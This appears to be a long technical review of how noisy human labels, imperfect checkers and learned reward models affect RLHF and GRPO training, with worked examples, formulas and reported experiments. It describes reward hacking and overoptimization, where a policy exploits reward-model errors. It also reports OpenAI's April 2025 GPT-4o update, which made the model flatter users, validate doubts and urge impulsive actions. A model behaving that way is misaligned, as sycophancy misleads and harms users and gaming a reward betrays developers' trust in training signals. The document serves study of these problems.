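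The correction helped in every case, usually more when more labels were flipped. Some of the DPO gains probably have little to do with flipped labels. IPO, an older alternative whose loss contains no flip rate, raised Llama's score on summaries with no added noise from 72.2% to 86.5%, slightly above the corrected loss. With 40% of labels flipped on the same task, a rival method, Dr.DPO, scored highest at 82.9%.

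This was also an easier test of the reward models than PPO. The researchers sampled 20 responses from the unchanged starting model and used the reward model to pick the best one, whereas PPO would have moved the policy toward whatever the reward model overrated.

The more basic limitation is that the method treats disagreement as error, because its derivation assumes that everyone would prefer the same response if there were no noise. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the correction turns the earlier 60/40 split of taste into 67/33. An assumed rate of 40% turns it into 100/0, as if everybody preferred A. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the assumed rate high to be safe, and prove that overestimating it does no harm if each pair has one right answer. On questions of taste, however, a high rate would erase the minority preference before the policy update begins. The method therefore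 suits labels on matters of fact better than labels on style, and most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified involved style or unclear requests.

### Approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

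OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

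Reweighting reward signals can make a model more flattering even if no individual signal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal takes 1 point off for flattery and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2. The advantage of a flattering answer changes sign, so every update now makes flattery more likely. This can happen even if every click is sincere. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

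OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch, partly because its tests relied on similar evidence. A small group of users tried the new model, and their thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the user metrics look good.

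## What random reward errors do to a policy update

In the GPT-4o update, the model learned to give a particular kind of answer because users' clicks favored it. Random errors, such as those a rater makes when concentration lapses, have no such consistent direction, so they cancel out over many responses. But each policy update uses only one batch of responses, and how much the errors distort that update depends on how the algorithm turns scores into advantages.

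### The average update stays the same

Suppose each score is the true reward r plus an error η that averages zero and doesn't depend on the response. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates the update from K sampled responses:

g = (1/K) · Σ ( r_k + η_k ) · ∇log π(y_k | x)

Because η is independent of the response, E( η · ∇log π ) is zero and the expected update stays the same, but the estimate is more scattered:

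added variance = σ_η² · E‖∇log π(y | x)‖² / K

Here σ_η is the standard deviation of the errors, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which studies policies that learn from simulated experience, proves a version of this for tasks with a reward at every step.

If the errors are about as large as the differences between the true rewards and their baseline, they roughly double the variance of the policy update, and it takes twice as many responses to offset the increase. If the errors are three times as large as those differences, it takes about ten times as many.

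A developer with a fixed labeling budget could instead pay for more accurate scores. Timor and colleagues show that the best choice minimizes the cost of a score times its error variance. Asking three raters instead of one triples the cost and cuts the variance to a third, so the product doesn't change. Rating three times as many responses once each reduces the rating noise just as much, and also reduces the random variation from sampling few responses. More careful rating is worth the money only if it cuts the variance by a larger factor than it raises the cost, or if responses are expensive to generate.

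These results assume a fresh error for every score, but a frozen reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time. Its errors act like random noise only to the extent that they vary haphazardly among similar responses. If the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn it.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

Language models are especially exposed to this noise because one score covers a whole response. The gradient ∇log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and the same error multiplies every term. Each term averages zero given the preceding text, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If all tokens contribute equally, an error in the score of a 400-token reply adds four times as much variance as the same error on a 100-token reply. Averaging the loss over tokens shrinks both the noise and the useful signal.

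Much of the reward signal may come from a few tokens. If a 300-token answer is good except for one wrong date, the ideal update would change the date and leave the rest alone. The actual update changes the probability of all 300 tokens according to a single number.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *S2T-RLHF* that an obvious remedy, dividing a response's score among its tokens, can backfire because people's preferences are noisy and apply to whole responses. They first divide the score among sentences, by replacing each sentence with variants and recording how the reward changes, then make limited adjustments within each sentence. They report steadier training with competitive results on preference alignment. Part of the reason for measuring sentences rather than words is probably that a single word's effect is harder to detect. Changing a word usually alters the true reward much less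 than changing a sentence, and the difference between two scores with independent errors has twice the error variance of one score.

PPO's critic gives the policy update some protection from random reward errors. It learns from many responses, so the errors partly average out in its predictions. However, it is trained on the same noisy scores, and a few bad ones can shift its predictions for prompts or phrasings that are rare in its training data.

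The setting λ determines which tokens a noisy score affects directly. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025), a study of reasoning models, used PPO with λ = 0.95. At that value, a token 50 places before the end of a response receives only about 8% of the final score directly (0.95 to the 50th power) and depends on the critic for the rest. A single bad score therefore mostly affects the last few dozen tokens, while earlier tokens are affected by whatever the critic has learned from previous bad scores.

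### Noise after group normalization

GRPO has no critic, but it divides by the group's standard deviation, which creates another problem. The table below applies the same four errors to two groups of responses. In group A the true rewards are nearly equal, and in group B they are far apart.

| Group | True reward | Error | Score received | Advantage without errors | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
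| A | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.46 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| A | 0.50 | +0.04 | 0.54 | 0 | +1.09 |
| A | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.47 |
| A | 0.48 | +0.05 | 0.53 | −1.41 | +0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.84 | +1.37 | +1.29 |
| B | 0.60 | +0.04 | 0.64 | +0.34 | +0.52 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.39 | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.15 | −1.37 | −1.37 |

In group A, the update lowers the probability of the best response the most and makes the worst one more likely. In group B, the responses stay in the same order and their advantages barely change.

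Without the division by the standard deviation, group A would do little harm, because its advantages would range from −0.045 to +0.035, compared with −0.355 to +0.335 in group B. GRPO multiplies the deviations in group A by about 31 and those in group B by about 4, so the update from the misleading group is as large as the update from the informative one. GRPO scales up a narrow spread of rewards in the same way whether the spread comes from real differences or from errors.

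On average, normalization preserves the true ranking of responses. Swapping the errors of any two responses gives an equally likely outcome, and averaging over both cases always gives the better response the higher advantage. But when the errors are larger than the real differences between responses, that average lead is small and only becomes clear over many groups.

Clipping limits the size of this mistake but doesn't change its direction. In group A, it lets the update lower the probability of each token in the best response by about 20%, whereas correct scores would have allowed a rise of about 20%. Later batches may then correct the mistake.

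### Pass/fail rewards and Youden's J

The effect of random errors is easiest to calculate when every response is either good or bad and the checker either accepts or rejects it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the case for GRPO. Suppose the checker accepts good responses at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and bad ones at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt are bad, the average reward is

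q = (1 − p) · TPR + p · FPR

A pass/fail reward with mean q has a standard deviation σ = √( q(1 − q) ). In a large group, the average advantage of a good response is (TPR − q)/σ and that of a bad one is (FPR − q)/σ. Subtracting removes q:

advantage gap = (TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts bad responses at a higher rate than good ones.

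For example, suppose the checker rejects 20% of good responses and accepts 30% of bad ones, and half the responses are bad. Then TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.3 and J is 0.5. The average reward is 0.55 and σ is just under 0.5, so the gap is about 1. A perfect checker would give a gap of 1/0.5 = 2, so the errors halve the push toward good responses without changing its direction.

The gap also determines how the share of bad responses changes during training:

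dp/dt = − η · (J / σ) · p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm needs both kinds of response to compare, and the other comes from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of the change. If J is positive, bad responses die out. If J is negative, they take over. If J is 0, the average update is zero and the policy drifts only because of random sampling. Rad and colleagues also find that clipping doesn't change this result when the steps are small, because its effect is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

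They summarize the case of J above 0 as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. As a rule of thumb, they say a J of 0.5 means about twice as many steps. The delay is often longer, because noise also changes σ. Their equation implies that, compared with a perfect checker, the checker from the example takes about 2.3 times as many steps to go from 50% to 90% good responses, and about 4.6 times as many to go from 50% to 99%. When nearly every response is good, a perfect checker produces a tiny σ, which magnifies the penalty on the few bad ones. A checker that still rejects good responses keeps σ large, so the last errors disappear slowly.

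J varies across prompts and can change during training. A checker with an average J of 0.5 can still have a negative J on a tenth of the prompts, and training would make the policy worse on those prompts. J can also fall as the policy changes, so a value measured before training may not hold later.

### What the KL penalty changes

A KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the starting model, so the policy settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens only the push from the reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy then settles at a strictly lower accuracy than with clean rewards, though still above the starting model's as long as J is positive. More training won't recover the lost accuracy.

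How much this matters depends on the coefficient β. For a prompt that the starting model gets right half the time, and the same checker with a J of 0.5, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 74% when β is 1. With a perfect checker, accuracy would approach 100%. When β is 0.1, accuracy ends above 99.9% with either checker. A much worse checker, with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives (a J of 0.1), would limit accuracy to about 88% even when β is 0.1. At the low values of β common in practice, the loss is serious mainly when J is close to zero.

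If J is negative, the penalty limits the damage but can't make the policy better than the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that, with the penalty, the policy still produces some good responses instead of only bad ones.

### Tests on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program, flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, and trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

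| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted, but the speed didn't fit as well. A J of −0.1 should push the policy more weakly than a J of 0.3, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time that a J of 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer programs, which hit the length limit and automatically received a reward of zero, lowering J further. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

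The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, as the formula predicts for hard problems. When a model is right 13% of the time, the gap J/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When the model is right 90% of the time, the order reverses, and the gap is 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only false positives. At equal J, random errors therefore do more harm when they affect the more common kind of response.

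The theory assumes that the checker's errors occur separately for each response. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares such errors with ones that affect a whole group at once. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 simple Python problems, where the reward was the share of three unit tests passed. They inverted all of a response's test results with 10% probability, deciding either separately for each response or once for the whole group.

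Inverting a whole group turns its advantages A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

(1 − f) · A + f · (−A) = (1 − 2f) · A

When 10% of rewards are flipped at random, each response keeps 80% of its advantage on average. Flipping each response's reward independently gives the same average reward for each response, but it makes comparisons within the group unreliable.

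The best validation reward was 0.900 with correct results, 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 with flips of single responses and 0.854 with flips of individual test results. The untrained model scored 0.487. A second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Groups in which every response is right probably explain part of the difference, and they become more common as the policy improves. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so all advantages are zero and the group doesn't affect the update. If the checker instead errs on 10% of responses independently, a group of eight right answers has a 57% chance of at least one false rejection. A single rejected answer receives an advantage of about −2.65, so a problem the policy has already mastered produces a large push in an arbitrary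 direction.

With whole-group flips, performance late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs up to 20% noise and was about two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could exceed one point. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise, where the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 81% to 76%, although the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was as high as with clean rewards. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem appeared, so a checker that always fails on the same problems could do more harm.

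### Tests on mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noisy rewards with PPO in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the main results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It still reached 72.02% when the researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, but it learned nothing when they inverted 50%.

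Rewards on a flipped question reinforce wrong answers and penalize correct ones, but the policy cannot distinguish flipped questions from the rest. As a result, 60% of the questions reinforce behavior that helps on mathematics in general, and the other 40% discourage it. The net reinforcement is a fifth of what it would be with no flipped questions, which was still enough for this model to improve.

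Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The equation describes an average over very large groups, while real groups are small and their updates fluctuate. These fluctuations may move a model that starts with less skill into a state from which a weak average update can't recover it, though this is a guess. The collapse does show that a positive J doesn't guarantee success in a real run.

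El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They flipped the verdict on each response separately and trained two small models with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy fell steadily with J.

| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
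| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points across all their experiments. Several features of their setup made the noise more harmful than in the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. The models were smaller, the errors affected single responses, and training used a KL penalty and no clipping. The training length was also fixed, so slower learning shows up as lower accuracy. In a short test, restoring the clip raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, apparently by limiting the size of bad updates.

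El Mansouri and colleagues also trained the same models with two learned reward models, counting any positive score as a pass. This setup is closer to RLHF, and here J failed to predict the result. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. A Llama-3.1-8B trained to judge answers accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%, for a J of 0.46. Given its higher J, AceMath should have produced better policies, but Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% with it, compared with 64.0% with the Llama-3.1-8B reward model. Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with AceMath. The researchers measured the error rates partly on right answers they had deliberately corrupted, and the policies' own mistakes may look different. A learned reward model's errors also depend on what a response contains, so they aren't random in the sense that the theory requires.

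### Wrong answer keys

Even when errors in an answer key look random, their effect on training depends on the policy. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label influences training only if the policy can generate responses that match it.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the answer key lists 3,871. The policy will almost never give that answer, so every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes no training signal. If the key instead lists 14, a common mistake that the model also makes, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones. J is then negative, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

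This distinction matters for claims that training on checkable tasks tolerates almost any amount of bad data. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, disputes earlier reports that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only about 5%. Zhu and Kang also disputed such reports, using answer keys built from the model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy then fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, dropping 9.0 points on MATH-500 when all the labels came from such answers. This figure may understate the harm, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were in fact right but had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker failed to recognize an equivalent form.

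### Why purely random rewards improved some models

A loss of only 9 points from a key made of wrong answers is surprisingly small. Even more surprisingly, Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improve on mathematics when a coin toss decides the reward. A coin toss has a J of 0, so the average push from the reward is zero and any improvement must come from somewhere else.

Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping explains how random rewards can improve accuracy. The upper clip takes effect when a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise that far, since it would reach 1.08, so the clip never stops it from rising. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the clip takes effect at 0.012. With random rewards, both tokens receive as many upward pushes as downward ones, but the clip cuts off more of the rare token's rises. On average, this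 could strengthen what the model already tends to do, which improves accuracy if its usual approach is a good one.

This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' finding that clipping has only a second-order effect. With an informative reward, the first-order push dominates. A coin-toss reward provides no first-order push, so a small bias repeated over hundreds of steps could matter. However, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower and upper clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so the net effect depends on which limit is active more often.

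Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. Peter Chen and colleagues argue that the gains come from the model's accuracy rather than clipping bias, since a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. This explains why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but less clearly why they would improve it. Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to contamination, arguing that the test problems had leaked into the training data and the random updates brought back memorized answers.

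Mao and colleagues tested these ideas on OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorized. Random rewards still produced large gains in some runs, so contamination can't be the whole explanation.

They then took one copy of the model from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after training on 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both copies learned from the same saved responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later copy had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy gained 0.6. Both copies had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the accuracy of the responses can't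 explain why the later copy gained more, and something in the starting model matters as well.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned any arithmetic from meaningless questions. It more likely became better at using a skill it already had, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be as superficial as a more reliable way of producing answers.

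The gains were also erratic. When the later copy trained on its own fresh responses, it gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that. Across twelve copies from this stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising the end-of-pretraining copy's score from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5% in every run. Random updates seem to change models in many different ways, some of which happen to help, so reporting only the best run means using the answer key to select it.

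Improvement over the starting model isn't enough to show that a policy learned from a noisy reward. Showing that requires a comparison with random rewards on the same model and task. Rad and colleagues included this comparison, and their model gained only 0.6 points with a J of 0. Lv and colleagues' run with rewards flipped on half of the questions served the same purpose and showed no learning. In both cases, the larger gains at lower noise rates must have come from the information left in the reward.

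## Reward-model errors on outputs unlike the training data

A learned reward model's errors depend on the text it scores, whereas the checkers in the last section mostly made errors at a fixed rate. The reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, but reinforcement learning gradually moves the policy away from such responses.

### How training moves the policy toward the errors

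Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model, which wrote most of the responses that people compared, so at first the reward model scores familiar text. Then a loop begins:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses. The reward model overrates some and underrates others.
2. The update makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that scored high by mistake.
3. The next batch contains more of them, and it resembles the comparison data a little less.
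4. With fewer similar examples to go on, the reward model makes larger errors, and the next update again favors the generous ones.

During training, the policy increasingly generates responses that the reward model overrates and stops generating those it underrates. The underrating errors therefore drop out of training instead of cancelling the overrating errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers gain 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and lose 1 point per 100 words after that. Suppose also that people compared only answers of 100 to 300 words. A reward model that has learned "1 point per 100 words" ranks the answers in every one of those comparisons correctly, but it gives 5 points to a 500-word answer that is worth 1. Collecting more comparisons in the same range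 of lengths would not reveal the error.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this problem as covariate shift, which means fitting a model on one distribution of inputs and using it on another. Training fits the reward model's weights to human preferences on the starting policy's responses. If no weights match human preferences on every response, the trained weights are generally not the best ones for a later policy. They are typically the best only for the first update, so the estimated policy gradient is generally wrong after that, even with unlimited comparisons and samples.

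Measurements of this growth in error are scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite one from outside reinforcement learning, in which a checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Even if a reward model's errors average to zero, the response with the highest score is likely to be overrated. The example below shows this with five responses.

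| Response | True reward | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

The errors add up to zero, but the top-scoring response, C, has the largest positive error. Its score is 1.4, while its true reward is 0.6, barely above the average of 0.52. A, the best response, has only the third-highest score.

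Over many such choices, picking the top score still helps. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centered on zero. The expected true reward of a response with score s is then

E( true reward | s ) = s · Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) )

If both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any high score is real and half is error.

| Responses to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
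|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The shortfall grows with the number of responses, but so does the true reward. Gao and colleagues (not the Gao, Alon and Metzler who ran the label-noise experiments) call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The effect explains why results fall short of the reward model's scores, but not why the true reward would fall.

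True reward falls under strong selection only if the reward model's errors are larger on some responses than on others. Suppose that familiar responses have an average true reward of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unfamiliar responses, which make up one in 1,000, have an average true reward of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. True rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The expected true reward of a response that scores 5 is then 4 if it is familiar but −0.4 if it is unfamiliar. Among responses that score above 5, unfamiliar ones outnumber familiar ones by about seven to one. Quality therefore improves under mild selection for high scores but declines when selection is extreme. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it caused most of the decline they observed.

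### The overoptimization curve

To see that decline, researchers have to measure the true reward throughout training, and human labels would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty.

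The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and followed this formula:

R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d ), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_init )

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy π_init. The distance d, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_init, is the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how much the policy gains per unit of distance at the start, and β is how quickly further movement reduces that gain.

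Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

d_peak = exp( α/β − 1 ), and R(d_peak) = β · d_peak

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, at a distance of about 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). It falls back to zero at a distance of about 12.2. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.2 and moves it to a KL of 41 nats, so a slightly more robust reward model can support about twice as much KL before the gain starts to fall. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

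Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed with size in the reinforcement learning runs. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Four times as much fresh data gave a large improvement, but four passes over the same data gave none. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

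Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the curve was d · (α − β · d). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000. Best-of-n used far less KL than PPO to reach the same proxy score, so a safe amount of KL for one method is a poor guide to the safe amount for the other.

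"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty to PPO did not change the gold reward at any given KL. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have. The paper cautions that this result might depend on its training settings.

A developer can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. New labels reduce the losses caused by unfamiliar responses, but not the overestimation from selecting on noise. The prediction must fail when k is large enough, because otherwise adding more rounds would raise the reward without limit.

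The gold model is the main weakness of this design. Real reward models learn from people's choices, which can differ from what those people want, as in the GPT-4o update. A policy that pleases labelers too much would still score well on the gold reward.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The same curve appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller policies, and those allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

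The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (April 2026) describes overoptimization as a problem across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished responses. It also argues that optimization systematically pushes a policy toward whatever the evaluator fails to register, which is too strong as a general rule. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy makes the same error for every response, selecting on it can't cause a decline, because the ranking of responses stays the same. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

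Aouad and colleagues took up a gap in the 2022 results, which gave no formula for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N responses scores about σ · √(2 log N) above the average, and selecting it takes about log N nats of KL. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a share p of all possible responses would suit a given prompt, at most about 2pM of those in the data do. Once the policy has enough KL to find the best of these, the data provide no further guidance, and more optimization risks following the reward model's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow only with log(pM), so a thousand times as many comparisons would justify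 about 7 more nats.

The proof treats the reward of every response as independent, although a real reward model learns something about one response from another. The formula still fit in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data support diminishing returns more strongly than the exact formula. The pattern persisted when simulated human noise changed 33.6% of the labels. However, these tests only selected or reweighted responses from an unchanged model, with at most 8,192 per prompt, so they couldn't produce the strange text that a policy may reach after many updates.

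Two of the 2022 conclusions look less general in newer work. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing, using language models to judge which of two stories is better. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained to predict which stories got more votes on Reddit, served as the true reward. Smaller judges were trained on its labels and then provided new preferences while the policy trained with DPO.

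In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict trained a policy of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo and had dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the final policy would win only about 15% of comparisons with the policy at its peak. Larger judges generally led to better policies, as in 2022. Unlike in 2022, policy size affected when the peak came, at least with reasoning judges. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Smaller policies were still near their best at the end. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

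The penalty for moving away from the starting model also had a different effect. Lowering DPO's penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from below 400 to about 1,120. These runs were short, so the policies may not have reached the point where a stronger penalty would have helped.

The gold ratings may not be fully reliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories written by a policy at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge clearly favored the policies trained by judges that gave direct verdicts, but a different judge preferred them in only 52.5% of 80 pairs. All these judges belong to the Qwen family, so some of the measured progress may reflect shared preferences.

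Overoptimization doesn't always occur within the length of a real training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy using a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, then compared the reward with an answer key for all 25,600 responses written during training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge never overrated the policy's answers on average. The result shows that a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes, although 100 steps is a short run and deciding whether an answer is correct is easier than judging a story.

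### When a KL penalty can't help

The curve suggests a simple precaution, which is to keep the policy close to the starting model, where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which means that

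e^(t·x) · P( X > x ) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Incomes and stock returns are common examples of heavy-tailed quantities. Bell curves are light-tailed.

The argument relies on rare but enormous reward errors. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses get a reward above 1,000, and the policy otherwise behaves like the starting model. Those responses add at least 10 to its average reward. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rare such responses were in that model.

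| Probability of a reward above t | t | New share of such responses | KL needed to add 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

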